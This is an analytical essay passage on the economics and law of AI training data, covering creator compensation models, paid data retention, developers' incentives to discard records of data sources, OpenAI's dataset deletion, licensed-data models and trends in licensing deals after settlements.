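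Paying creators can also reduce their sales. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated content, as some stock photography sites do. One of the model's two creators produces better work than the other. Each pays a fixed cost to stay on the platform, and a creator who leaves takes her training data with her. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI-generated content.

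Luo and colleagues compare two policies. Under the first, creators must allow training if they want to sell on the platform, and they are not paid for it. Under the second, they can opt out of training and still sell, and the platform splits part of its AI revenue equally among the creators who allow training.

Without compensation, the platform has to keep the price of creators' work low enough that the lower-quality creator still makes sales. Otherwise she would leave, and the AI would get worse. With compensation, her share of AI revenue is enough to keep her on the platform, so the platform raises the price of creators' work. She loses all her sales and stays only as a supplier of training data, even though the AI content has the same quality and price under both policies.

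Both creators earn more with compensation, and the combined benefit to creators, consumers and the platform rises. Consumers are worse off, partly because the platform charges more for creators' work. These results depend on how much effort AI content takes to produce and how the platform pays creators. If the effort is high, customers may return to the creators. If the platform pays according to each creator's contribution, a creator whose data adds little may leave.

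The photographer has much less bargaining power than these creators. Luo and colleagues assume that the platform's AI gets worse when a creator leaves, as might happen if the platform has to renew a training licence. But a developer that copied the photographer's website last year can keep using the finished model whatever she does.

Companies might also pay people not to opt out. Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, consider a mobile network operator that has trained a model on its customers' records and would have to remove a customer's records on request. Removing records makes the model less accurate, and retraining it takes computing time.

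The operator offers customers a price for each unit of data they leave in the model and raises the price each round. Each customer decides how much to sell and when, so the operator doesn't need to know how much anyone values privacy. In 5,000 simulated runs, this produced at least 99% of the overall benefit an operator could achieve if it knew every customer's preferences.

Han and colleagues' result comes from simulated customers whose preferences follow simple formulas. Real customers may not understand what they are giving up, and the operator has to be able to remove the data of those who refuse. Generous payments could also attract people who never intended to leave. *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (2023), which studies a model that many users train together, warns that some may request deletion just to be paid to stay.

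### Losing the records

A developer that is unsure whether its data is lawful has a reason not to keep or publish records of the data's sources. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that fear of legal claims, especially over copyright, may discourage developers from disclosing their training data. The GDPR may add to this incentive, because a developer has fewer duties toward people it can't identify in its data.

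If destroying records reduced the chance of a sanction from one in five to one in twenty, the sanction needed to deter a $100 million gain would rise from $500 million to $2 billion. US copyright law partly offsets this by setting the maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement at five times the ordinary maximum. But a court can award the higher damages only if somebody discovers and proves the infringement.

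OpenAI's deletion of two datasets, Books1 and Books2, shows how hard it is to establish a developer's motive. According to LegalReader, the company deleted them in 2022, a year before it faced any copyright lawsuit. They are the only training datasets it says it has deleted. OpenAI first said it deleted them because it was no longer using them, then argued that its reasons were protected by lawyer-client confidentiality.

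In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' communications about deleting data that came from the pirate library LibGen. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that she considered them "likely probative of willfulness". But she did not apply an exception to confidentiality for communications that further a crime or fraud. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, noted that little was public about OpenAI's reasons for the deletion. The deletion is well documented, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to avoid liability.

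### Open weights and safer data

A developer that fears a deletion order could release its model's weights first, so that copies would survive the order. There is no clear example of a developer releasing a model for that reason. Doing so would also hurt the developer's business, because competitors could use the model for free. Copyright owners could test the model for memorised works without going through the developer's filters, and those tests might increase the chance of a sanction.

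Strict remedies could also lead developers to avoid useful data. *Copyright Meets the Colossus*, in the University of Miami Business Law Review, argues that expensive licences might lead them to use more public-domain and open-access material, making training data less diverse and models worse. Fan and colleagues measured a small loss in performance on medical questions, which gives this argument limited support.

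Some developers have trained their models on licensed or openly available data. *Dream machine* (2026) cites Adobe's Firefly image and video models and Moonvalley's video model, Marey. These examples are good evidence that developers can build commercial products this way, but not that the products perform as well as they would with unrestricted data. Firefly also drew criticism because its training data included AI-generated stock images. A licence for such an image doesn't guarantee that the people whose work influenced it had agreed.

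Developers could prepare for later opt-outs by training separate modules, as FlexOlmo does. They would have a stronger reason to accept the extra cost if courts let them remove one module instead of deleting the whole model. An order covering any model trained "in whole or in part" on unlawful data might still require them to delete the whole model. FlexOlmo is evidence that the method works, but because researchers developed it, it isn't evidence that fear of legal action has led companies to adopt the method.

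### Which companies can afford to pay

Large settlements are easier for large companies to absorb. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment equalled about 15% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The same sum would cover more than ten years of research and development computing at MiniMax, which spent $141 million on it over one year. If licences become expensive, small companies may also struggle to enter the market.

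Financial penalties may deter a very small company less than a large one, because it can't lose more than it owns. For a start-up with $20 million, the threat of a $500 million fine has about the same effect as the threat of a $50 million fine. The threat of losing its model might deter it more.

The evidence on competition is mixed. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) had found 91 public licensing deals by June 2026. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta, which fits the concern about large companies. But the AI music start-up Klay obtained licences from all three major record groups, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Neither source shows how many smaller developers gave up because they couldn't afford licences.

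### Did large settlements increase licensing?

*Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (Nolan, 2025) reported the terms of the *Bartz* settlement on 5 September 2025, which is a convenient date for a before-and-after comparison. The following month, the commentary *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) called the settlement a turning point in how companies must acquire data. The number of public deals since then only weakly supports that prediction.

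| Year | Public licensing deals | Deals for live access or attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 2 |
| 2024 | 28 | 11 |
| 2025 | Fewer than in 2024 | 18 |
| 2026, projected in June | 36 | 34 |

Media and the Machine counted no licensing deals in 2022, and most of the growth since then came before the settlement. The largest agreement with a disclosed value dates from May 2024, and Reddit's deal with Google, worth about $60 million a year, dates from early 2024 (Quartz, 2026). The number of deals fell in 2025. If the projection for 2026 is right, licensing increased after the settlement, but that doesn't mean the settlement caused the increase.

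Developers increasingly want current material that their products can retrieve and credit when answering a question, and news publishers account for 48 of the 91 deals. A settlement over old pirated books does not explain that demand well. Developers also had more money to spend by 2026 and faced many other lawsuits.

The count also misses most of the market. A former Meta dealmaker told Media and the Machine's founder that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. Anthropic has never disclosed a licensing deal, although an executive at a data supplier thinks it has paid for content privately. A change in the number of public deals might therefore reflect how willing companies are to announce them. A better test would include private deals and compare how book licensing changed after the settlement with how news and music licensing changed over the same period.

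The link between legal action and licensing is much clearer in the music industry, where Universal and Warner settled with Udio under agreements that also provided for licensed models. But even when a lawsuit leads to a licence, the creators may not share the money. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, the companies that gather other people's work, while documented royalties for creators were close to zero.
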